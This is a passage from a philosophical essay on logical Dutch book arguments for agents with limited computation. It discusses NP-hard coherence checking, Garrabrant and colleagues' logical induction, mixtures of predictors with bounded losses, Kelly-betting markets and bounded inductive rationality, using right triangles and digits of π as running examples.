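Computer scientists count a problem as easy if some program solves it in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. The class NP contains problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A fast method for any of these would give a fast method for everything in NP, and most researchers believe no such method exists. Dragonevskiy cites a 1988 paper by Georgakopoulos and colleagues for the result that checking a list of prices for coherence is NP-complete.

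Checking whether prices are coherent is hard because it can require solving an NP-complete problem, such as whether any exam timetable meets several hundred conditions at once. Suppose the agent prices a bet on each condition at $1, and each bet pays $1 if its condition is met. If some timetable meets all the conditions, there is a world in which every bet pays, and the prices are coherent. If none does, a bookie can sell the agent all the bets, and at least one must fail, so the agent is certain to lose $1 or more. A fast test for coherence would therefore solve the timetable problem too. Checking coherence is no harder than solving an NP-complete problem, because *m* coherent prices are a weighted average of the bets' payoffs in at most *m* + 1 worlds, and a program can check those worlds and weights quickly once someone supplies them.

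In *Against the Possibility of a Formal Account of Rationality*, Lingamneni (2013) uses results like this to propose that any principle meant to constrain rational agents must come with a polynomial-time method for following it. Full coherence fails this test, assuming that NP-complete problems have no fast solution. Isaac Levi had held that agents are bound by the ideal standard anyway, and should approach it as closely as they can through "training and education" and "prosthetic devices". Lingamneni replies that if the hardest of these problems take exponential time, as many researchers suspect, an agent can write down questions in minutes that it could not be sure of answering before the heat death of the universe. Better devices would hardly help, because a computer twice as fast could handle only a few more claims.

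This argument hardly helps the agent with the triangle. Squaring two forty-digit legs takes about 3,200 single-digit multiplications, which a phone does in well under a second. A requirement to know the third side therefore passes Lingamneni's test. But Lingamneni treats passing the test as necessary, not sufficient, so it doesn't follow that rational agents have to meet the requirement.

### Small books and easy books

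We could limit the bookie by letting it combine only a few claims at a time. Dragonevskiy defines a series of bookies that may bet on at most *k* claims at once, and only if a known rule of inference connects them. For any fixed *k*, a program can search for all such books in polynomial time. For example, forty claims contain 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, and each triple has at most eight combinations of true and false.

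Prices can pass all of these checks and still allow a Dutch book. The agent that priced 984, 985 and 986 at $0.40, $0.40 and $0.30 is safe from a bookie that can combine only two claims. The prices of 984 and 985 add up to $0.80, and the other pairs add up to $0.70. A total below $1 is fine for two lengths, since the third might be the right one. Only a bookie that bets on all three can make a sure profit, which is ten cents. If there are ten candidate lengths and the agent prices each at $0.11, any nine add up to $0.99, so the bookie has to bet on all ten. For any limit on the number of bets, some prices are safe from every book within the limit but not from a book with one more bet.

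Dragonevskiy concludes that a limited agent can be coherent only up to some value of *k*. This scale is useful, but the size of a book is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. Finding the book with ten bets takes one addition. The book against the agent with prices of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 has only one bet, the purchase of 985 for $0.40. Nobody can choose that bet reliably without working out the third side. Dragonevskiy's bookies start with a list of the possible worlds, so they never have to discover that 984 is impossible. To decide which answer-dependent books should count, we have to limit what the bookie can compute.

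Two preprints from 2026, neither yet peer-reviewed, look for Dutch books against language models that take little computation to find. Dragonevskiy found that models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters had nearly coherent credences within one question format, but a bookie could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked by comparing formats, or a claim with its negation. A model that priced a claim and its negation at $0.65 each would lose this much. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) ask models for probabilities of related future events, in separate chats and in a single chat, and check for violations such as pricing a broader claim below a narrower one. They find that models generally violate Bayes's rule when updating, but do much better when they can reason at length and run code. Both studies look for price-only books, which a bookie can find without knowing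 any answers, so they don't show how the models would fare against answer-dependent books.

### Markets, proofs and traders

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues limit the bookie's computing time. Their agent publishes prices for every sentence of a formal language and revises them every day, forever. The paper calls the bookies "traders" and the sequence of price lists a "market". On day *n* the price of a sentence A is P*ₙ*(A), and anyone may buy or sell A at that price.

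A slow process publishes theorems in the background. For example, by day *n* it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters from the usual axioms of arithmetic. A world is still open on day *n* if it makes all the published theorems true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. Until the process publishes a theorem about the triangle, the third side is 984 in some open worlds. Open worlds resemble Pettigrew's personally possible worlds, except that they are ruled out by published theorems rather than by the agent's own reasoning.

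A trader is a program that takes the day number *n* and outputs a trading strategy for that day, such as buying more of a sentence the further its price falls below $0.30. It must finish in time polynomial in *n*. Its orders can depend on all the prices so far, including today's, but must vary continuously with those prices.

A trader's net worth in a world W is its cash plus the value of its shares, where each share is worth $1 if its sentence is true in W and nothing otherwise. If T*ᵢ* is the trader's trade on day *i*, its net worth in W on day *n* is W(T₁ + T₂ + … + T*ₙ*). The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over every day *n* and every world still open on day *n*, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market that no polynomial-time trader exploits is a logical inductor.

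Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50 and could lose all of it, because the sentence is still false in some open worlds. On day 10 the proof rules out those worlds. The trader's ten shares are now worth $10, so it is $5 ahead. It gains another $0.50 every day after that, and so it exploits the market.

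A Dutch book must make a profit in every world, but a trader can exploit a market without a guaranteed profit. Suppose the price of a sentence keeps sinking towards zero. A trader can buy one share for at most $0.50, another for at most $0.25, another for at most $0.125, and so on, acquiring any number of shares without spending more than $1 in total. If the theorem-proving process never refutes the sentence, there is always an open world in which all those shares pay. A logical inductor therefore can't let the price of an irrefutable sentence sink to zero, even though the trader that would exploit it might never be paid.

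The limit on losses matters too. Garrabrant and colleagues describe claims that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block depends on one remote digit of π, and all its claims are true if the digit is even and false if it is odd. If nobody can predict the digits, $0.50 is a sensible price for each claim. A trader that buys every claim will make $500 million if a block of a billion comes out true, and lose the same amount if it comes out false. The next block is ten times as large, so no fixed sum covers the trader's possible losses. The trader therefore doesn't exploit the market, however much it wins.

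Valuing shares across worlds also answers a worry from informal discussions of logical Dutch books, that a bet on an open conjecture may never pay out because nobody may ever prove or refute it. If bets pay only when a proof arrives, a bookie can punish an agent for pricing two exclusive claims A and B too high compared with "A or B", but not for pricing them too low, because a proof of "A or B" may come without a proof of either. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a trader that buys ten shares of one sentence at $0.20 and ten of another at $0.30, for $5 in total. Once the process proves that at least one of the sentences is true, the shares are worth at least $10 in every open world. Under the definition, the trader has then gained at least $5, even if no proof ever settles which sentence is true.

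### Prices that defeat every trader

The infinitely many traders can all react to today's prices, so it isn't obvious that any market could avoid being exploited. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a market exists by giving an algorithm for setting its prices.

Suppose one trader bets on one claim, "the third side is 985", and its rule is to buy 0.9 − *p* shares when the price is *p*, selling if the price is above $0.90. We adjust the price by adding the number of shares the trader buys or subtracting the number it sells, keeping the price between $0 and $1. At $0.40 the trader buys half a share, so the price moves to 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, where the trader does nothing. If the trader has instead worked out the third side and buys one share at any price, the adjustment moves the price to $1 and leaves it there. The trader keeps buying but makes no profit, because it pays $1 for a share worth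 $1.

When there are many claims, their prices have to be set together. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous adjustment of this kind leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only claims priced at $1 and sells only claims priced at $0, so it can't profit in any world.

A trader's orders have to vary continuously with the price. Otherwise, given a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below $0.50, a trader could buy below $0.50, sell at $0.50 or above, and profit at every price. If its orders vary continuously, there must be a price in between at which it neither buys nor sells. The exact prices may be impossible for a program to write down, so the algorithm searches for nearby ones at which the trader gains at most 2⁻*ⁿ* dollars on day *n*. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never adds up to more than 1, the trader can't gain more than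 $1 in total.

The algorithm then combines all the traders into one. It lists every pairing of a program with a polynomial time limit and cuts off any program that exceeds its limit, so the list includes every polynomial-time trader. On day *n* it uses the first *n* traders on the list. It makes copies of each with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any order that could take a copy over its budget in some open world. It weights the orders from the copy of trader *k* with budget *b* by 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾ and adds them all up, so the copies can lose at most $2 in total. If any trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would have a large enough budget to do so. The combined trader would get a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains, and the other copies couldn't lose enough to cancel them. But the algorithm chooses each day's prices so that the combined trader never gains more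 than $1 in total. Therefore no trader on the list exploits the market.

The algorithm succeeds by doing far more work than the traders it faces. Each day it runs more of them, then searches possible price lists by brute force. The construction shows that an agent with enough time can meet the standard. It doesn't show how an agent could protect itself in the position of the agent with the triangle, which lost because it had done less computing than the bookie.

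### A triangle every day

To apply the criterion we need an endless supply of triangles. The one with sides 696, 697 and 985 belongs to an infinite family of right triangles whose sides are whole numbers and whose legs differ by 1:

| Day | Legs | Third side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 and 21 | 29 |
| 3 | 119 and 120 | 169 |
| 4 | 696 and 697 | 985 |
| 5 | 4,059 and 4,060 | 5,741 |

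The legs reach forty digits on day 52. Suppose the agent never learns, and each day prices the true length at $0.40 and the whole numbers on either side of it at $0.30 each. Squaring an *n*-digit number by the school method takes about *n*² single-digit multiplications, so a trader can find the third side of the *n*th triangle in polynomial time. It buys a share of the true length for $0.40, waits until the theorem-proving process confirms the answer, and then repeats the trade with that day's triangle. After a hundred trades it is $60 ahead, and it has never had more than $0.40 at risk. Its gains grow without limit, so the agent is not a logical inductor.

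Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call provability induction. Suppose a program writes an endless series of provable sentences A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, producing the *n*th in time polynomial in *n*. Then P*ₙ*(A*ₙ*) approaches 1. If every sentence in the series is refutable instead, the limit is 0. For the triangles, the price of each true length on its own day is therefore above $0.99 from some day onwards, and above $0.999 from some later day onwards.

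A trader doesn't need to square the legs, because the parity check works for every triangle in this family. A logical inductor's prices must eventually reflect every shortcut that an efficient program could use on an endless series of bets, including shortcuts that nobody has noticed. This standard is stricter than judging an agent by its own estimate of how much computation a problem takes, since an agent that had missed the parity check could still pass that test.

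Limiting the bookie's computing time doesn't limit it to problems that are easy for the agent. A trader can choose an exam timetable and then write down several hundred conditions that the timetable meets. The trader then knows that some timetable meets them all, while someone who sees only the conditions may face an exponential search. If a trader produces such puzzles every day by a fixed polynomial-time rule, provability induction applies, and the market's prices for "some timetable meets these conditions" must approach $1. The agent could price these claims correctly without any search if it found the trader's rule and ran the same program, but it has no quick way to find that rule.

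A trader can also list true sentences that it cannot prove. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no single proof covers every input. Each run takes much longer than the last. The sentence "the *n*th output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down and true for every *n*, so its price on day *n* must approach $1 as *n* grows, perhaps long before anyone could finish the *n*th run.

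The separate sentences "the *n*th output is 0", "is 1" and "is 2" are harder to price because a trader may be unable to determine which is true. But it can still add up the three prices. If the total kept coming to $1.10, a trader could make a price-only book by selling one share of each, gaining ten cents whatever the output. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the total must approach $1, and that the same holds for any series of groups in which exactly one sentence per group is true. The result also extends to more complicated relations. If exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, the seven prices must eventually add up to about $3, even while the market cannot determine which three are true.

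### Digits that no trader can predict

Savage's example of a remote digit of π shows what happens when a trader can't compute the answer. Garrabrant and colleagues use the Ackermann function to choose digit positions that grow much faster than *n*, because known methods compute the *n*th digit in time polynomial in *n*. In its usual form, the function gives positions 3, 7 and 61 on the first three days and a position on the fourth that is too large to write out. A trader can easily write down the sentence "the digit at today's position is a 7", but as far as anyone knows, it can't tell whether the sentence is true.

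Suppose 7s make up one digit in ten at these positions, and no trader can pick out an infinite set of days, even by using the market's prices, on which 7s are more or less common. Then the price on day *n* must approach $0.10. If prices kept falling to $0.07, a trader could buy whenever they did, waiting for earlier bets to settle to limit its risk. A thousand shares would cost $70 and bring in about $100. If prices kept rising to $0.13, the trader could profit by selling instead. Each share's price goes to $0 or $1 once the theorem-proving process reaches its digit.

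The result depends on the digits being unpredictable, which nobody has proved. If they are, the market's price is close to Good's credence of about 1/10. That credence was an exception to his theory, but here it follows from an argument about betting.

An agent that sells a bet on one of these digits for $0.10 is certain to lose $0.90 if the digit is a 7. That loss is as certain as the $0.60 loss on the triangle. The criterion treats the two differently because an efficient program could keep finding bets like the one on 985 forever, but no efficient program could do this with the digits.

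### One triangle is not enough

All of these requirements concern endless series. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. A trader can gain only a finite amount in finitely many days, so those days can't determine whether its total gains are limited. In their example, a market prices every sentence at 0 on the 23rd day and is still a logical inductor.

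An agent may therefore be a logical inductor even if, on day 4, it sold the bet on 985 for $0.40, priced the three lengths at $0.40, $0.40 and $0.30, or was certain of 984. For a single triangle, the criterion doesn't even distinguish the price-only book from the answer-dependent one.

A sharper definition wouldn't remove this difficulty, because polynomial time describes how running time grows as problems get larger, so it doesn't apply to a single problem. A program with the number 985 written into it gives the third side of our triangle immediately, and a program with 984 written into it gives a wrong answer just as fast. Both are polynomial-time traders. We might want to exclude the first program, since its author must have done the calculation or been lucky, but we can't identify it by its running time. Complexity theory does offer a measure of the kind Eells lacked, but it applies to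 infinite sequences of questions, not individual facts.

To judge a single sale, we would have to specify the bookie's resources, such as a pencil and ten seconds. An agent betting on a triangle with forty-digit legs would then be open to criticism if the bookie had a phone, but not if the bookie had only a pencil. But the agent quotes the same prices for the same reasons in both cases, so it would be odd if its rationality depended on which bookie we had in mind. The choice of resources also matters for an endless series of sales. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their framework would work with other limits, and that giving traders less time would produce "dumber" inductors that run faster.

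### No deadline

Even if a single day doesn't matter, the theorems don't guarantee that the agent learns reasonably soon. Provability induction implies that the price of the true length will eventually stay above $0.99, but it doesn't bound how long this takes. An agent could sell bets on the true answer for $0.40 on each of the first billion days and still satisfy the criterion. Limiting the total loss over a finite series of bets requires a different kind of theorem.

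Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no computable rule could give a deadline for every theorem. Suppose such a rule told us, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price would be within that margin of $1 if the sentence was provable. We could then find out whether any sentence is provable by running two searches side by side. One would look for a proof, and the other would look for a margin and a day after its deadline on which the price is still too low. If the sentence has no proof, a logical inductor's price for it settles somewhere below $1, so the second search would succeed. One of the searches would always give us the answer, but no program can decide provability for every sentence of arithmetic. The proof does not rule out working out a deadline for an easy series such as the triangles.

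Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm's running time as "abysmal" and call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They compare it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out but which has influenced practical methods in statistics and machine learning. The algorithm also doesn't choose which questions to work on. An agent considering a $10 bet needs to know whether finding the third side is worth the effort, but a logical inductor keeps refining all its prices at once.

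### A reasoner midway through its deductions

Informal work on logical Dutch books suggests a standard that applies on a single day. The reasoner has a program that searches for contradictions, and the standard constrains the reasoner's credences using only what the search has found so far. The bookie knows no more logic than this. All credences must lie between 0 and 1. If the search has shown that the negation of a claim is contradictory, the claim must have credence 1. If it has shown that two claims contradict each other, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of their separate credences.

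An agent that meets these conditions may price the three lengths at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 until the search rules one of them out. Once the search has shown that the third side is 985, the agent can never sell a bet on that length for $0.40, whereas a logical inductor may do so on finitely many days. In this respect the conditions work like Pettigrew's norm, except that they use the output of a program instead of everything the agent has ruled out.

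These conditions have gaps, though, because they use only contradictions within a single claim or between two. Suppose the search has found that three exams can't all take place on Monday, although any two of them can. An agent that values a $1 bet on each exam being on Monday at $0.90 will buy all three bets for $2.70 and get back at most $2. Neither of the conditions about contradictions directly forbids these prices. That work also leaves open whether meeting the conditions protects an agent from every book that a bookie with the same knowledge could make.

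The same approach yields a rule for how credences should change as the search goes on. Suppose a reasoner has credence 0.4 in a claim and gives a probability of 0.2 to the search refuting it in the next hour. If it does, the credence falls to 0. If the hour passes without a refutation, the credence should rise to 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, because the average of the two possible credences, weighted by their probabilities, has to equal the original 0.4. Searching without finding a contradiction is therefore evidence for the claim.

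The argument for this rule is a Dutch book spread over time, which requires a bookie that can bet on what the search will report and then settle those bets. This bookie has more power than the one at the start of the argument, which was supposed to know no more logic than the reasoner. The reasoner must also already recognise that the possible reports exclude one another and cover every case, and someone midway through their deductions may not have worked this out. The informal work also doesn't show that any set of credences can satisfy both this rule and the conditions for a single day.

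## Learning from logical losses as one learns from empirical ones

A logical inductor must eventually stop selling bets on the true length for $0.40, but it may sell a billion of them first. In the informal exchange about the triangle, one side proposed that an agent may fall for some Dutch books, as long as there is a limit on how much it can lose before it learns to avoid them.

The proposal drops any principled distinction between logical and empirical mistakes. Someone who doesn't yet know that the sun rises every morning can learn it by watching, and a few early wrong guesses don't make them irrational. In the same way, an agent could learn to price triangles, and could even learn that its prices should add up to $1.

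### When to stop betting

The other side thought that ordinary probabilities, relative to what the agent currently knows, were already enough, since nobody can get an agent that has them to make a series of trades that returns it to its starting position with less money. In the worst case, a bookie knows the agent's limits and offers only bets that the agent will lose. But an agent betting on horses could meet such a bookie too. In both cases, an agent that keeps losing can infer that the bookie knows more and stop accepting the bets.

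The first side agreed, and added that we avoid some bookies because we have lost to them and others because we knew from the start that we would lose. Under the proposal, these cases differ only in how confident we were beforehand that the bookie would win. An agent that refuses to pay $1.10 for one bet on each length doesn't need to lose ten cents first, because it was already confident that only one of the bets would pay. The classical theory assumes that every agent knows the laws of probability from the start, and the first side did not object to this for agents with enough computing power.

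They still disagreed about whether the laws bind an agent that cannot enforce them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on AI safety, makes the first side's point that satisfying the laws takes computation, so we cannot expect estimates made with limited computation to satisfy them.

The two sides have little to argue about when an agent only has to add three prices. But with forty connected claims, talking about "probabilities relative to what the agent knows" means assuming that the agent can see all the logical connections among the things it knows, and the first side seems right that no real agent can. The second side can answer that the laws of probability still determine which way to correct a mistake. If the agent notices that three of its prices add up to $1.10 when they should add up to $1, it should lower them. Both sides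 would make this correction, and they disagree only about whether the agent was breaking a rule before it noticed.

### Six bits, however many triangles

An agent can limit its total losses by combining several predictors, which are programs that give credences for the possible lengths of each triangle. The agent gives each predictor a starting weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and sets its price for a length at the weighted average of the predictors' credences. When the agent learns the true length, it applies conditioning to predictors instead of worlds, multiplying each predictor's weight by the credence that predictor gave to the true length and then rescaling the weights to add up to 1.

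We can measure the agent's losses with the logarithmic score. An agent with credence *p* in the true length loses log₂(1/*p*) bits, so it loses nothing at a credence of 1, one bit at 1/2 and two bits at 1/4. Its total loss over a series of triangles is log₂(1/*P*), where *P* is the product of its credences in the true lengths.

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), a machine-learning paper, gives a short proof of the limit. If we multiply together all the prices that the agent gave to the true lengths, the result is the average of the same products for the predictors, weighted by their starting weights. Nothing in this average is negative, so it is at least *w* times the product for any one predictor with starting weight *w*. Taking logarithms gives

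agent's total loss ≤ predictor's total loss + log₂(1/*w*).

Suppose the agent gives a weight of 1/64 to a predictor that squares the legs and is always right. That predictor loses nothing, so the agent loses at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits in total, however many triangles it sees.

The table shows what happens if the other 63/64 of the weight is on the agent's old habit of pricing the true length at $0.40 and its two neighbours at $0.30 each. A bookie buys one $1 bet on the true length of each triangle.

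| Triangle | Weight on the predictor that squares the legs | Agent's price for the true length | Agent's loss on the bet | Total logarithmic loss so far, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.02 | $0.41 | $0.59 | 1.29 |
| 2nd | 0.04 | $0.42 | $0.58 | 2.53 |
| 4th | 0.20 | $0.52 | $0.48 | 4.61 |
| 6th | 0.61 | $0.76 | $0.24 | 5.67 |
| 8th | 0.91 | $0.94 | $0.06 | 5.94 |
| 10th | 0.98 | $0.99 | $0.01 | 5.99 |

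The bookie makes about $3.02 in total, however long the series continues, whereas an agent that never learned would have lost $60 after a hundred triangles. The bits also give a limit in dollars, because an agent that sells a $1 bet on the true length at price *p* loses 1 − *p*, which is never more than the natural logarithm of 1/*p*. Its total losses are therefore at most the natural logarithm of 64, or $4.16, whatever the other predictors are. This limit holds only for $1 stakes, so the agent also has to refuse a bookie who wants to start with a $1 million bet.

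*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) derives the same limit from a betting market. Each trader stakes the share of their wealth that gives it the fastest expected growth, which is called Kelly betting. The market price is then the average of the traders' credences, weighted by their wealth, and money moves between them exactly as Bayes's rule would move the weights. A trader who starts with 1/64 of all the money can double that share at most six times before owning everything, which gives the six-bit limit. The limit holds for any series of outcomes, even one that an adversary chooses.

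But this limit only compares the agent's loss with its predictors' losses. If the best predictor gives every true length a credence of 0.9, it loses about 0.15 bits per triangle, and the limit on the agent's loss after a hundred triangles is about 21 bits instead of 6. A predictor that once gives the true length a credence of 0 loses all its weight and never gets any back, so a program that occasionally makes arithmetic errors shouldn't give its answers a credence of 1. The limit also does little to protect the agent on the first triangle, where it loses $0.59 instead of $0.60.

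The main limitation is that the agent must be able to run the predictor before it quotes a price. If the legs have forty digits and the agent has ten seconds, it has to leave out the predictor that squares them, and the six-bit limit no longer applies. The online post *thoughts on logical dutch book arguments* describes logical uncertainty as the task of designing a quick program to predict the result of a slower one. For the triangles, it would be enough to check which candidate is odd. But many calculations have no known shortcut, and for those the agent needs another basis for its prices.

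### Learning from the bookie's choices

An informal discussion of bets on the digits of π suggests that the loser could use the bookie's picks to predict the digits. One contributor pointed out that someone who knows the digits can take money from anyone who thinks they are evenly distributed past some point. To avoid these losses, the loser needs the hypothesis that this person will pick the right number. The contributor thought this hypothesis was only about as complex as a program that computes π, and was willing to call the bets a Dutch book until the loser had thought of the hypothesis.

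Complexity matters because a common weighting scheme halves a predictor's starting weight for each extra bit in its program, so short programs cost the agent less. But a short program can still take a very long time to reach a remote digit of π. The predictor "the bookie's side of the bet wins" is both short and quick because it doesn't compute π.

Suppose the bookie first names a length and commits to buying a bet on it, and the agent then sets the price. The agent gives a weight of 1/64 to a predictor that forecasts a win for the bookie's side, and the remaining 63/64 to its usual credence of 0.4. If the bookie always names the true length, the weights and prices are the same as in the table. By the tenth triangle, the agent charges $0.99 for a bet on whatever length the bookie names, and it has lost less than six bits in total without calculating any of the lengths itself.

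The agent has to hold the bookie to the side the bookie named, buying or selling. Otherwise the bookie could ask to buy a bet on 984, hear a price close to $1, and then sell instead. A committed bookie that bluffs this way loses nearly a dollar. A cleverer bookie might lose a small bet on purpose to discredit the predictor, so the agent should also give some weight to a predictor that gives the bookie only a nine-in-ten chance of winning.

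But in the usual Dutch book argument, the agent quotes its prices before the bookie chooses what to buy or sell, so the predictor comes too late to help. If the agent can't work out the third side, the bookie can buy the bet on the true length at whatever price the agent quoted. The agent can protect itself only by selling at $1 and buying at $0, which in effect means it has stopped betting, as the second side of the exchange recommended.

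An agent can learn from its losses without giving up its credences. It can have a credence of 0.4 that the side is 985 and a credence of 0.99 that it is 985 if this bookie wants to buy the bet. Its losses are evidence about only the second credence. This supports the view, held by the second side of the debate, that an agent can keep its probabilities relative to present knowledge after meeting a better-informed bookie, though it can no longer treat them as prices at which it would trade with anyone.

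It could also bet less instead of stopping. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a Kelly bettor who stakes a fraction of the usual amount bets as if their credence lay between their own and the market's. An agent with a credence of 0.4 that faces a market price of $0.80 and stakes a quarter of the usual amount bets as if its credence were 0.7. If the fraction is zero, the agent accepts the market price and doesn't bet. In theory, rational traders who face other rational traders should all do this, because the price reflects at least as much information as any of them has. In practice people trade anyway, and Beygelzimer and colleagues propose a way for a trader to learn the best fraction from experience.

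### Learning which recommendations to follow

The mixture sets prices, but agents also have to choose between actions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider an agent that faces an endless series of choices. Each time, it picks an option, estimates that option's reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward. The theory doesn't define what rewards the other options would have given.

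The agent has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward for it. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not be higher on average, in the long run, than the rewards it gets. Second, it needs a reason not to believe any hypothesis that infinitely often promises more than the agent's own estimate. It must keep testing such a hypothesis by following its recommendation, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

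In one of their examples, the agent chooses in each round between a known amount *x*, which varies, and a binary digit far into the expansion of π, which pays 0 or 1. One hypothesis always recommends the known amount and promises exactly *x*. This promise always holds, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least *x*. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis will pay 0.5 on average, which is more than promised, so its estimates must eventually be at least 0.49 too. The same applies to promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. Since the estimates can't be too high on average, the agent must actually earn the larger of *x* and 0.5. To do this, it must take the digit when *x* is below 0.5 and the known amount when *x* is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

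Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that if a quick program can identify an option with a guaranteed minimum reward, the agent will do at least that well on average in the long run. Refusing a bet guarantees no loss, so an agent that keeps meeting a bookie who knows the third side will eventually lose nothing on average, even if it can never work out the side itself. They describe this as immunity to schemes for extracting money.

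This guarantee is weaker than the six-bit limit because it applies only to the average. An agent could lose $0.60 on each of the 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th triangles, and so on. It would lose $12 on the first million triangles, and its total losses would grow without limit, but its average loss per triangle would shrink to zero.

An agent that chooses between options has less to learn from than the mixture does. When the length of a triangle is known, the mixture can score every predictor, including those to which it gives little weight. The agent learns only the reward from the option it chose, so it has to keep giving up reward to run tests. To build such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or as much of it as it can afford, and the highest bidder pays its bid, makes the choice and receives the reward. Each hypothesis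 also gets a small allowance every round, so that even one that has lost everything can eventually bid again. The allowances in a round shrink towards zero, but their total over all rounds so far grows without limit. This total bounds how far the agent can overestimate its rewards. In their example, it is about 12 after a thousand rounds and 24 after a million.

The agent also needs time to run its hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an agent that covers every hypothesis computable within a given time limit needs slightly more time than that limit. Their theory can't be used to judge a single choice. They accept that their agent may choose badly at first, and hold that in practice no theory could give us the odds at which to bet on an open question such as Goldbach's conjecture.

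### Same trade, same loss

None of these methods depends on whether a loss came from ignorance of mathematics or of the world. A predictor that starts with a weight of 1/64 and always picks the winning horse also limits the agent's losses to six bits. This gives some support for treating the two kinds of ignorance alike, and an example in the discussion of π makes the case more clearly.

Suppose A implies B, but the agent hasn't noticed. It has a credence of 0.5 in each and treats them as independent, so its credence that both are true is 0.25. It sells a bet that A is false for $0.50 and a bet that A and B are both true for $0.25. Because A implies B, exactly one of these bets pays out $1, so the agent loses $0.25 whatever happens.

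Suppose instead that A does not imply B, but the buyer has seen evidence that B is true if A is. The agent has the same credences, sells the same two bets, and again loses $0.25. The contributor asked why only the first agent counts as incoherent.

The standard answer is that the second agent could have won. If A had been true and B false, neither bet would have paid and it would have kept $0.75, which was impossible for the first agent. But both agents had a credence of 0.25 in that outcome and neither could rule it out without further thought or evidence, so the difference couldn't have guided their choices. Pettigrew agrees about the effect of learning, since on his account deduction and observation both work by ruling out possibilities.

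He attributes the asymmetry between logic and facts to the resources needed to learn them. An agent that could think without using any resources would have to know all of logic, but it would still need resources to make observations.

This reply leaves much of the no-difference view intact, because the same rule applies to both kinds of learning. A defender of a deeper difference could say that the two kinds differ in difficulty for a good reason. The agent already has everything it needs to work out the third side, but it has no way to learn the result of tomorrow's race today. That is probably the best case for a difference in kind, but it applies fully only to an agent with unlimited time. Observation can also be the easier way to learn a mathematical fact. If the legs are 696 and 697 millimetres long, the agent can measure the third side with a tape and read off 985.

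Even an agent that could compute without limit would not be certain of everything. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a choice between two options. The first pays 0.5 for certain, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this problem and 0 otherwise. An agent certain that it would choose the first option would know that the second was worth 1, and would choose that instead. If it was certain that it would choose the second, it would know that the second was worth nothing, and would choose the first. So no agent can know its choice in advance and always choose what it knows to be best. Yet the output of a known program is a mathematical fact, like the length of a triangle's side. Pettigrew's explanation therefore needs an exception for an agent's own choices, and perhaps for anything that depends on them. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent avoids the contradiction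 because it learns from its rewards to take the certain 0.5 nearly every time.

The online post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes another uncomfortable consequence of treating the two kinds of ignorance alike. An AI that can't compute the millionth digit of π has to write a second program that can. The second program will face counterfactual mugging, a known puzzle in decision theory. If the digit is even, someone will ask the program for $100. If the digit is odd, the same person will pay it $10,000, but only if the program would have paid the $100 had the digit been even.

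For the AI, writing a program that pays is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI considers odd and even equally likely, the bet has an expected value of $4,950, so the AI should write a program that pays $100 even when the program has computed the digit and found it to be even. But if the AI itself would refuse to pay once it knew the digit, it would want its successor to follow a different policy from its own. To avoid this mismatch, the AI would have to keep acting on its original credences about mathematics after computing the digit.

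Many people who would pay if a coin toss decided the matter will hesitate to pay for the sake of a case that is arithmetically impossible. The same argument applies to both, so anyone who accepts it for coins needs a reason to reject it for digits. The fact that the digit could not have been odd is such a reason only if it mattered to the AI before it could compute the digit, and according to the no-difference view, it did not.

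Whatever an agent thinks about these cases, it can also practice for bets on triangles, which it cannot do for a bet on tomorrow's race. It can make up its own triangles, quote prices under a time limit, and then work out the answers without one. If its practice triangles are like the ones a bookie will offer, it can learn which of its quick predictors to trust, and use up most of its six bits before it sells any bets.

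## What a sure loss shows about the agent who suffers it

Practice will reduce an agent's losses, but it doesn't tell us whether the agent's past losses were signs of bad reasoning. Dutch book arguments assume that something is wrong with an agent who finds a set of bets acceptable when the set is guaranteed to lose. Smithies and Pettigrew could both accept that sentence and still disagree about the agent with the triangle, because they would interpret "guaranteed" differently.

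### Three meanings of "guaranteed"

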